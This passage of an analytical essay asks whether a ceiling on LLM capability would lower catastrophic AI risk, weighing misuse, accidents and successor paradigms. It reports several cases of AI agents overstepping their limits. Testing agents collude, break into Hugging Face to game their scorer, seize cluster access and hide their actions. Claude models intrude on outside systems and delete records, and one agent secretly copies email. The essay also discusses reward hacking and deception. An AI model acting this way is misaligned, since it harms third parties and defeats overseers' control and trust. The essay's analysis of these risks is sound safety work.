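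Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues more modestly that extreme risks may be real, but researchers have limited resources and should deal with more urgent harms first. This argument doesn't assume that anyone has been distracted, but it does depend on how likely the extreme risks are, which the Distraction Argument cannot establish. If a ceiling makes rogue AI unlikely for the next decade, work on rogue AI prevents less harm in that decade, and the case for spending the money on fixing biased software or defending against misuse is stronger.

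### What a 70 per cent belief is worth

If the current approach has a ceiling, AI built with it is less likely to take control from people, but misuse and accidents are almost as likely. How much this should lower one's estimate of the chance of a takeover depends on how confident one is that the ceiling exists and is low enough to prevent one.

Suppose that, over some period, the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent if LLMs have no ceiling, and the chance of a catastrophe through misuse or accident is 5 per cent whether or not they have one. Both numbers are invented. The table treats the two dangers as mutually exclusive so that their chances can be added.

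| Belief about the ceiling | Chance of takeover | Chance of any of these catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 10% | 15% |
| 70% likely, and certain to prevent a takeover if it exists | 3% | 8% |
| 70% likely, and as likely as not to be low enough | 6.5% | 11.5% |

In the second row, the remaining risk is the 30 per cent chance of no ceiling multiplied by 10 per cent. Being 70 per cent confident in a ceiling can therefore lower the estimated chance of a takeover by at most 70 per cent, whatever the starting estimate. A tenfold reduction would require 90 per cent confidence in a ceiling that is certain to prevent a takeover. The total risk falls by less than half, because the ceiling does not change the risks from misuse and accidents.

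Few arguments for a ceiling justify that kind of confidence. The 76 per cent in the AAAI survey is the share of respondents who doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI, not the probability that they were right. A system could also fall short of AGI and still have the abilities a takeover requires. For example, even if its error rate in medicine could never fall below a certain level, it might still be able to copy itself to another computer.

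People can also count the same ceiling twice. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent may already have allowed for a ceiling. If she is 70 per cent sure that the current approach has a ceiling low enough to prevent a takeover, her 10 per cent implies a risk of about 33 per cent without one, and she has no reason to lower her estimate again. The ceiling also reduces the risk only while the current approach dominates. If she expects that to last ten years, she needs a separate estimate for whatever developers build afterwards.

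## Could a system with a ceiling still cause a catastrophe?

AI agents with obvious weaknesses have already broken into companies that nobody told them to attack, and criminals have used LLMs to steal the personal data of tens of thousands of people. These events caused harm, but nothing like mass death or lasting damage to society. A ceiling would leave these dangers in place. We can only infer how much worse they could get, and the evidence differs greatly between computer attacks, biological weapons and military mistakes.

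### Mediocre AI with too much access

Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay from March 2023, argued that AI does not have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. Readers had wondered why he suddenly shared the fears of Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk when he thought that LLMs had little to do with AGI. He answered that his opinion of LLMs had not changed. In the near term he feared "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. His reasoning has four steps:

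1. The harm someone can do depends more on power than on intelligence, and power often comes down to access.
2. Companies are giving LLMs access to other software and to people.
3. LLMs are unreliable, nobody controls them well, and criminals have noticed them.
4. LLMs can therefore do serious harm without being anywhere near AGI.

Marcus illustrated the first step by imagining an idiot with the nuclear codes, who would need very little intelligence to destroy the world. For the second, he cited Adept AI, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate almost any software. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had also warned that LLMs would make online fraud faster, more convincing and more common.

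An idiot with launch codes is dangerous only because other people built the weapons and gave him the codes. Most people who would like to cause a catastrophe have no such access, and getting it takes skill. Access also depends partly on intelligence. People connect more of their accounts to a system that does useful work, and a system that is good at hacking can break into accounts it was never given. The argument that access makes a limited system dangerous is most useful as advice to operators, who cannot easily make a model wiser but can choose not to connect it to the payments system.

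Serious harm would also have to go through further steps to become a catastrophe. Marcus suggested that terrorism aided by LLMs, perhaps combined with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or to the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than COVID-19. Each step is possible, but if four steps must happen in turn and each has a one in ten chance, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. Marcus acknowledged that nobody knows the real probability and claimed only that it is not zero. He was less worried about extinction. According to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), he said a few months later that AI's existential threats might be overblown.

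Companies now routinely connect agents to code, browsers and email, which supports what Marcus wrote about access. The word "mediocre" fits today's systems less well. Marcus agreed in an August 2026 PBS interview with Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, that the systems were getting stronger, though he still thought them "not actually that smart". He attributed their strength partly to loops developers had added, which make a system repeat a task until it gets it right.

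### One success in ten

An attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once, while a bank or an airline has to succeed nearly every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the chance that all of them succeed is p^n. An attack that works 30 per cent of the time therefore has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^10) of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A customer-service agent with the same success rate would handle ten refunds in a row correctly about six times in a million.

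| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically never |
| 10% | 65% | practically never |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | almost always | 35% |
| 99% | almost always | 90% |

An error floor that makes a system useless as a bank clerk may therefore hardly matter to a thief. But if the system lacks an ability that the attack requires, p is zero however many attempts are made, unless a person supplies the missing part.

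The attempts also have to be independent, which they seldom are. Suppose the average success rate is 30 per cent because 60 per cent of targets are immune and attempts on the rest succeed 75 per cent of the time. An attacker who tries one randomly chosen target ten times then has only about a 40 per cent chance of getting in, because repetition doesn't help against an immune target. An attacker who tries ten different targets once each still has a 97 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Repetition therefore helps a criminal who will rob anyone more than a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

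Many cyberattacks are easy to retry. An attempt takes little computation, the attacker often learns at once whether it worked, and the police may be in another country. Failures can alert the defenders, but an attacker with thousands of possible targets can try another.

Someone building a physical weapon has to buy materials, find somewhere to work and spend weeks or months on each attempt. A failure may injure them or attract the police, and they may never find out what went wrong. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, a person who can make only two has a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. They can ask an LLM to redraft the plan as often as they like, but they cannot learn from the redrafts whether the plan works.

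### Cyberattacks

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even at 7 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten more attempts would be about half. In a real attack, however, a company's security staff might notice the intruder and cut it off.

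In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, which none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI was judging its own product, and calling a model dangerous can be good publicity. But it also restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities, which it is unlikely to have done for publicity alone.

The best evidence of actual misuse involves much cheaper models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (November 2026) describes a free program that connects an LLM to hacking tools. Its developer released it in July, saying it was for authorised security tests. He or she withdrew it in October after criminals had used it, but copies still circulate. The program lets people with minimal technical skill attack several organisations at once. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing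 a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions.

The alert also says that an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream organisations. The FBI's statement in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, so it would be wrong to count 2,250 successful break-ins.

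ARTEX can use the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but researchers who examined some attackers' machines found that Chinese models were the most common there, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, partly because they cost little. Criminals who are content with cheap models would lose nothing if the best ones stopped improving. They also put up with faults. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* notes that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but works so fast that defenders have little time to respond.

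A ceiling could still help defenders in the long run. If attackers' tools stopped improving, security staff could identify and fix the weaknesses those tools can find, whereas now each new model may find weaknesses that the last one missed.

These attacks are thefts and intrusions. To kill people in large numbers, attackers would have to disable electricity, water or hospitals in many places at once and keep them disabled for a long time. Breaking into a shared supplier can give attackers access to many organisations, which makes simultaneous damage easier to imagine. But people who use such tools for money have little reason to destroy the economy they steal from, and engineers would start restoring services right away. A cyberattack could cause a catastrophe without better AI, but nobody has shown that this is likely.

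### Biological weapons

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 that tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work in biology. Among the 153 participants, access to LLMs made no statistically significant difference on the main measure.

The result counts against the idea that any novice with a chatbot becomes a competent biologist. It is weaker evidence against smaller effects, because a trial of this size can easily miss them. Suppose an LLM doubles the share of novices who succeed at a difficult procedure, from 5 to 10 per cent. A trial with about 76 people in each group would detect a significant difference only about one time in five. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced.

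Developers have become less reassuring. WDBO, an American radio station, quotes an Anthropic report on the company's biological safeguards, which on earlier models were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Today's models can assist with complex research, and Anthropic writes that for these the evidence "is no longer certain" and that it cannot repeat its former assurance. It now restricts many more biological questions, though it does not claim that its models would enable anyone to make a weapon.

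Models' refusals are not a dependable safeguard either. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when operating a computer. Such help may be worth very little to someone who still has to do the practical work.

AI-assisted break-ins into computer systems often succeed, but much more has to go wrong before one becomes a catastrophe. A biological attack is far harder to carry out, and a failed attempt is a serious setback for the attacker, but an infectious pathogen copies itself, so one success might be enough. A model that cannot do laboratory work is less useful to a novice than to a trained biologist who lacks only some piece of knowledge, so a ceiling of that kind would protect people much less from the biologist than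 from the novice.

### Military warnings

Nuclear weapons come closest to Marcus's example of the idiot, because they already exist and a mistake may be enough to set them off. In September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported American missile launches after detecting sunlight on clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as a hostile missile, and the battery's crew shot it down, killing both airmen.

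Neither system used an LLM, and neither needed to be intelligent to be dangerous. False alarms are a greater problem when the event being detected is rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000. It would give about a hundred false alarms for every real one, so an officer who believed its alarms would be wrong about 99 per cent of the time. Automation bias makes the officer more likely to believe them.

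AI could reduce false alarms by comparing more sources of information. It could also turn ambiguous signals into a fluent, confident summary, making it harder for an officer in Petrov's position to doubt the warning. A ceiling on intelligence would not prevent this, and an error rate that can't be reduced below some floor is part of the danger. Safety depends mainly on how much time people have and whether they can check the warning by other means before acting.

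### The break-in at Hugging Face

Misuse and military error both require people to do something dangerous with AI, but in July 2026 AI agents did something dangerous that no person had asked for. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an independent inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

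OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and some exercises were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents stuck on these exercises began leaving messages for one another in a shared system. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

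Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes the disclosed damage as limited. At that time Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

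OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop this. One team noticed unapproved messages and internet access in late May. In early July, security staff repaired a system that the agents had overloaded. The repair erased an earlier message board, but the staff didn't understand how important it was. Agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion.

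Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the automated scorer for their test. Early reports had said that they wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce them. In their messages, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the operation did nothing to improve their results.

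The independent investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to analyse most of these with AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent also disguised some of what it was doing, though only on a small scale. The investigators could therefore be wrong about motives and details, but they are unlikely to be wrong about whether the attack happened or roughly how large it was.

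### Bad software, or aims that nobody set?

In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) called the supposed rogue AI "really just bad software". He had already told PBS that OpenAI failed to take basic precautions, such as isolating the agents properly and monitoring them. One agent had written that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and no monitor was looking for such remarks. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, similarly said in Scientific American that the system had cheated to do what it was asked to do.

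OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. When the company later ran the models with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring system, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* interprets the same events as misalignment. It recalls the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. That AI would also be doing only what it was told. For some years, people had dismissed this worry because LLMs seemed merely to imitate human text. The essay argues that the worry has returned because training agents to succeed at tasks favours whatever leads to success, including things the developers would forbid.

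The essay came out before the August reports and wrongly assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers. The correction strengthens its case, because the agents were trying to fool the scorer, an aim that no operator had set. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own exercises, because the results would help the group. Another agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". OpenAI concludes that its agents readily adopted goals from one another. A few agents read the message board and refused to take part, so the behaviour was not inevitable even with the safeguards off.

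The two interpretations are compatible. A program can be badly built and also steer persistently towards a result its builders did not want, and that steering may be the flaw. This is true whether or not the agents wanted anything in the human sense. Marcus himself comes close to the second view in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), where he complained that "you can't really align" LLMs, because they may do harm even when told not to.

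If the main fault was careless engineering, a ceiling is largely irrelevant. The agents did damage without being very intelligent, by Marcus's standard, and similar accidents will happen wherever operators are as careless. But the remedies would be familiar ones, such as better isolation, monitoring and legal liability, and they should keep working if AI stops improving.

If the main fault was that the agents pursued aims nobody had set, then a limited loss of control has already happened without AGI, and any ceiling must be above the level at which it begins. LeCun's argument that today's systems are too limited to escape human control can then hold only for larger and longer escapes, where the evidence so far supports it. The agents overloaded a system they depended on, interfered with one another's work and spent days on a check that did not exist. OpenAI began shutting down the tests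 the same day the alarm went off. Agents could take power from governments only if they avoided such mistakes or people took much longer to notice.

### Counting the incidents

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports that nobody had detected them at the time. Even at this low rate, one for every 47,000 runs, a million runs would produce about 21 incidents.

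According to Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026), Anthropic blamed badly configured tests, wrong information given to the models, and too little monitoring. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes one case in which Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records. This fits Marcus's interpretation well, since the model had apparently mistaken a real company for part of an exercise. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

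In August, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI agents took unapproved action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to KRDO, an American broadcaster. Most of these cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Misconfiguration cannot explain the actions, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. The institute's rate of 8 per cent is hardly comparable with Anthropic's, which is thousands of times lower, because Anthropic was counting intrusions in tests that were mostly cut off from the internet.

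Wider counts disagree just as much. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded about 340 loss-of-control incidents in the 30 days to 7 August. That is 11.3 a day, slightly above its earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, lists only 59 from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The two organisations must be counting very different things. Either number could rise because more agents are in use or more people are watching for trouble, so a rise would not by itself show that each agent had become more dangerous.

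Public information is also late and incomplete. In Manifold's list, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Companies may well be concealing worse incidents. This possibility is a reason for uncertainty, but it is not evidence that such incidents exist.

The recorded incidents also vary in seriousness. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about loss of control, told an audience in India that month that such events had so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets. An agent trading with stolen information could do great damage, but Russell raised this only as a possibility.

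### Damage that builds up

A society could also suffer lasting damage without any single disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and overwhelming, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative one develops through many smaller harms, which interact and weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

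This route does not require AGI, because fraud, break-ins, false information and dependence on unreliable systems can all spread with the AI that exists now. Marcus, who has a milder version of this worry, told Axios that low-quality AI content was gradually ruining the internet, and that such problems were built into LLMs and would not go away.

Small harms do not always add up to a large one, however, because people repair damage. Suppose that AI incidents destroy 1 per cent of a society's capacity to function every month, and that people repair a tenth of the accumulated damage each month. The damage stops growing when it reaches 10 per cent. With five times as many incidents, it levels off at 50 per cent, which would be a catastrophe by most standards. If the number of incidents stays the same but people repair only a twentieth of the damage each month, it levels off at 20 per cent.

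The argument is therefore most convincing for harms that also slow repair. Widespread forged evidence, for example, might make it harder for courts and voters to agree on what went wrong, and programmers who have stopped writing code may take longer to fix a failure. But societies have adapted to earlier nuisances of this kind. Spam once threatened to make email useless, and filters now catch most of it.

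Accumulative risk is also hard to test, because almost any bad trend seems to confirm it and AI is rarely the only cause of such a trend. Recovery times would be better evidence. If hospitals and companies took longer to recover from each successive attack of similar size, damage would be building up faster than it was being repaired. If they recovered faster each time, the number of incidents could keep rising for years without bringing a collapse any closer.

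## If this approach stalls, does the danger end with it?

If LLMs stall before they reach AGI, researchers will look for another way to get there, with far more chips and money than they had before LLMs. A ceiling on LLMs would therefore postpone the dangers of AGI, and nobody knows for how long. The delay would be most useful if people could use it to develop precautions that also work for the successor, which may work quite differently from an LLM.

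### A limit on one kind of AI

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes answers people who infer from the limits of LLMs that fears about AI are mistaken. He doubts that LLMs will ever become transformative and still thinks AI may kill everyone. His argument has four steps:

1. Human brains can invent science and run companies, so some algorithm can do these things.
2. Sooner or later someone will run such an algorithm on computer chips, perhaps 100 times faster than a brain and in a great many copies.
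3. Whether that AI is safe depends on how it works and what it aims at, and the failings of LLMs reveal little about either.
4. A limit on LLMs is therefore a reason to expect dangerous AI later, but hardly a reason to expect it to be safe.

The writer Venkatesh Rao argues in an essay that a model trained on internet text won't become a powerful agent, although an AI trained with a robot body might. Byrnes replies that people will then build the AI with the robot body, so Rao should have asked whether that one would be dangerous. Byrnes also thinks Sarah Constantin should have chosen a different title for her essay "Why I am not an AI doomer", because she accepts that AGI would by default kill everyone and doubts only that it will come soon and through scaling LLMs.

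The argument is sound but incomplete. "Sooner or later" could mean ten years or two hundred, and a two-hundred-year delay would matter a great deal. The argument also doesn't establish how dangerous the successor would be. LeCun agrees with Byrnes that the current approach has a ceiling, but disagrees with him about nearly everything that follows from it. He accepts the first two steps of the argument but trusts engineers to make such machines safe.

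Byrnes adds that he would worry slightly less if he believed LLMs could become transformative. He thinks they are a comparatively safe kind of AI, and if they can't become transformative, he expects a more dangerous kind to do so. In the argument from limitations, by contrast, the weakness of LLMs is reassuring.

### How long until the next advance?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried in May 2026 to put numbers on the delay. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last big advance happened *a* years ago, the chance that the next one takes more than *t* years from now is

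a / (a + t)

The formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. More than *t* years remain exactly when the *a* years already gone make up less than a/(a + t) of the gap, and under this assumption the probability of that is a/(a + t).

The transformer appeared in 2017, so *a* is 9 for an advance of that size. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so there is a 25 per cent chance that the advance comes within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so for an advance that big the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within just over five. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should allow a one-in-four chance that the paradigm arrives within three to five years. Many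 people who expect LLMs to reach AGI without one think it will take about as long.

The result depends heavily on which landmark one picks from his list.

| Last advance of the required size | Years ago | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
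| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander uses the middle two rows because he thinks AGI will probably use neural networks, and deep learning too. His reasons are that sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong at the transformer, and that the brain is itself a neural network. Byrnes disagrees about deep learning because the brain's networks differ from deep ones in several ways, and he considers a method outside deep learning the most likely route to AGI. On his view, the deep-learning row would be more suitable.

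The list was also made with hindsight. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate sentences, and few people saw it as a landmark in AI. Its successor may already have been published, in which case someone still has to notice it, and the formula is little help in predicting how long that will take.

A reasonable alternative to Lindy's law is to assume that major advances are equally likely in every year. Alexander lists four advances at least as big as the transformer in about 70 years, or roughly one every 18 years. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3/18), or about 15 per cent, and the chance within nine years is 39 per cent. These figures are lower than Alexander's 25 and 50 per cent, but still high enough to be a concern.

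He thinks his own figures are too cautious because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. If research effort doubles every three years, the field will do as much work in the next 2.7 years as it did in the last nine. But later ideas may be harder to find than earlier ones, and much of the new effort goes into improving LLMs. The growth in researchers could therefore shorten the wait considerably or only offset the growing difficulty.

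A further assumption is that one advance would be enough. AGI might instead need two advances as big as the transformer, with the wait for the second starting only after the first arrives. If each wait follows the formula with *a* = 9, the chance of having both within three years is about 4 per cent instead of 25, and within nine years about 18 per cent instead of 50. LLMs may well lack more than one thing. Different sceptics have named lasting memory, learning on the job and a dependable model of the physical world, and nobody knows whether one idea would supply all three.

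Alexander also argues, without using Lindy's law, that AI companies have no reason to gamble on other approaches as long as scaling LLMs works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the alternatives they already have, and then progress at the old rate once one of them works. This happened on a small scale when developers turned from larger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning and chains of thought. But after expert systems disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, it took more than 20 years to get the data and chips that neural networks needed. Companies now have both, which is the best reason to think the next delay would be shorter.

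### Chips waiting for a better idea

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander says that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a successor to the transformer could skip this stage because the data centres already exist. On this argument, machines built for one method can run a better one as soon as somebody finds it. People in the field call this stored-up computing power an overhang.

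A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. It assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training, and that the work divides perfectly among the chips.

| Training run | Operations | On 10 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for a brain-like successor | 2 × 10^22 | 2 months | 8 minutes |
| A human lifetime of thinking, by one rough estimate | 3 × 10^23 | 2.4 years | 2 hours |
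| GPT-4 (2022) | 2 × 10^25 | 160 years | 6 days |

Real runs take longer because chips wait for one another and some steps have to happen in sequence. Even so, if a method needed as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, a company with 100,000 chips could try it several times a day, while hardly anyone could have tried it even once in 2017.

The lifetime estimate comes from a discussion of Byrnes's later work. The commenter who gave it added that this much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would probably cost about $30,000 five years later. If AGI becomes possible roughly when researchers can afford many experiments on that scale, it should become possible about now. Another commenter asked why a lifetime should be the standard, when evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain that does the learning. Researchers who have to repeat part of evolution's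 search will need vastly more computation. The first commenter agreed that both possibilities deserve some weight, and put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20 per cent if progress with LLMs stalls. That is about half of what Alexander's formula gives for an advance as big as deep learning, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because such an advance would still have to be developed into a working AGI.

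The chips already built would help some successors to LLMs less than others. Methods based on logic run less well on them, and a method that learns by acting in the real world would still have to wait for the results of its actions, however many chips it had. The chips are also in use serving customers, although a stall in LLMs might free many of them.

### A small team and a short warning

Byrnes himself thinks the successor may not need the data centres at all. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes a future in which a small group builds a "brain-like" AI that goes from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, and possibly within weeks. His central guesses are:

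- someone will probably find the method in 5 to 25 years;
- training it will take about a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest LLMs of 2022, so that one gaming GPU might suffice;
- once it does anything impressive, superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario allows for millions;
- tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train it.

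Byrnes bases most of this on the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of some 100 million similar units, each with about six layers, and he considers it a single general learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used this same brain design to learn to farm, do calculus and fly to the moon, none of which their ancestors had to do on the savannah. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that LLMs lack it, so their developers compensate with enormous amounts of data, chips and labour.

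The suddenness comes from a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. An LLM easily acquires human knowledge by imitating text, so it becomes useful early, but he thinks it then struggles to go much further. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess, so it would look useless for a long time. By the time it could do something that LLMs can't, it would have solved nearly all the hard problems, and more training would take it past human level.

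The cortex shows that a better learning algorithm is possible, but it shows much less about how soon anyone will find it. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century and, as Byrnes himself says, have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. One reader found this reassuring. Most people expect AGI soon because LLMs have succeeded, the reader argued, so if LLMs fail, there is no strong reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. Byrnes answers that deep learning was a neglected field as late as 2012 and that LLMs went from nothing to GPT-4 in five years. Both examples are fair, but they come from the small set of ideas that worked.

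We can't infer how complicated the algorithm is from the small size of the genome, either. Another reader pointed out that a small genome has ample room for, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution proceeds by small steps that must each be useful when they happen, so a machine with half of the innovations should already be useful. If so, people would see weak versions before strong ones. The best reply in the discussion compares the brain to a steam engine. Engineers improved steam engines gradually, but a copy of a modern one, built part by part, may not run until the last part is in place.

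Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes the most useful objection, because it accepts that LLMs may not suffice. He expects early versions of a new method to be inefficient, so that they first work on a huge cluster of chips, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation of human text, since that would make it useful sooner. Both would lengthen the transition and give people some warning. Even in Go, he estimates, a program in the style of AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled amateur to far beyond the best human. An increase that large is a real obstacle for a team with ten chips, but a company with idle data centres could decide to make it in an afternoon, which removes part of the delay he expects.

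Byrnes replies that adding imitation would hinder a brain-like learner, much as a student who reflexively repeated everything she heard would learn less than one who said "huh?". He gives no evidence from working systems, because no such system exists. Most of his numbers also lack such evidence. One commenter, who takes the possibility seriously, put the chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks at about 3 per cent. That is the extreme form of the scenario, and Byrnes allows up to two years for that transition.

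The sceptics get some support from the alternatives to the transformer that researchers have already built, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba. According to another participant in the discussion, these match the transformer without substantially exceeding it. He concludes that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. But all of them learn to predict text with deep networks, so the bottleneck may belong to that whole way of learning, as someone else replied. If so, their results are evidence that small changes won't help, but we can't infer from them whether large changes would.

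Byrnes makes a sudden successor to the current approach a possibility worth preparing for, but he doesn't show that one is likely. His argument requires intelligence to have a simple core, someone to discover that core within decades, training to need very little compute, and the final stretch of development to be short. The evidence for the last three is mostly his own judgment.

### Which safety work would carry over?

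Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them say, when asked, that the path might change, but they plan as though it won't. If he is right about the approach that will succeed LLMs, some of what they are learning will be of little use.

His reason, given in *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), is that when an LLM does something clever, the explanation is almost entirely that a person might have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network would produce it with a probability of 10^−50. Pre-training raises that to 0.1 per cent, human feedback to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning with checked answers to 30 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training accounts for about 95 per cent of the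 increase.

On an ordinary scale it contributed almost nothing, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is not much use. Byrnes's scale is the right one for judging where an ability came from, but it is less clearly right for predicting how the finished system will behave, since reinforcement learning can make a rare habit three hundred times more common. He recognises this, and expects LLMs to become more deceptive as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit that expectation.

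When people in ordinary text are kind, they are seldom planning a betrayal, so a model that imitates them will mostly be kind in the same way. An AI that learns only from reward doesn't pick up kindness like this. Byrnes gives the example of a woman watching a man queue for ice cream. She learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but that won't make her want to queue unless she already likes ice cream. Similarly, an AI could learn exactly how kindness works by watching people and still have no wish to be kind. That wish would have to come from its reward function, the code that scores what it does, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that would produce it. An AI can also satisfy its reward function in ways its designers didn't intend. One program that learned to play Tetris paused the game forever so that it would never lose.

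Cohen and Hutter support half of this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. Their conclusion is about systems that imitate, so it applies less to LLMs after heavy reinforcement learning, and not at all to a successor that doesn't imitate. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says that judging such a successor by LLMs is like judging people by frogfish because people and frogfish are both animals.

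The table shows roughly how different kinds of safety work would fare if the successor learns mainly from reward. The last column is a judgment, since nobody can test it yet.

| Safety work | What it depends on | Use for such a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The system reasons in words | Little, unless developers build in readable reasoning |
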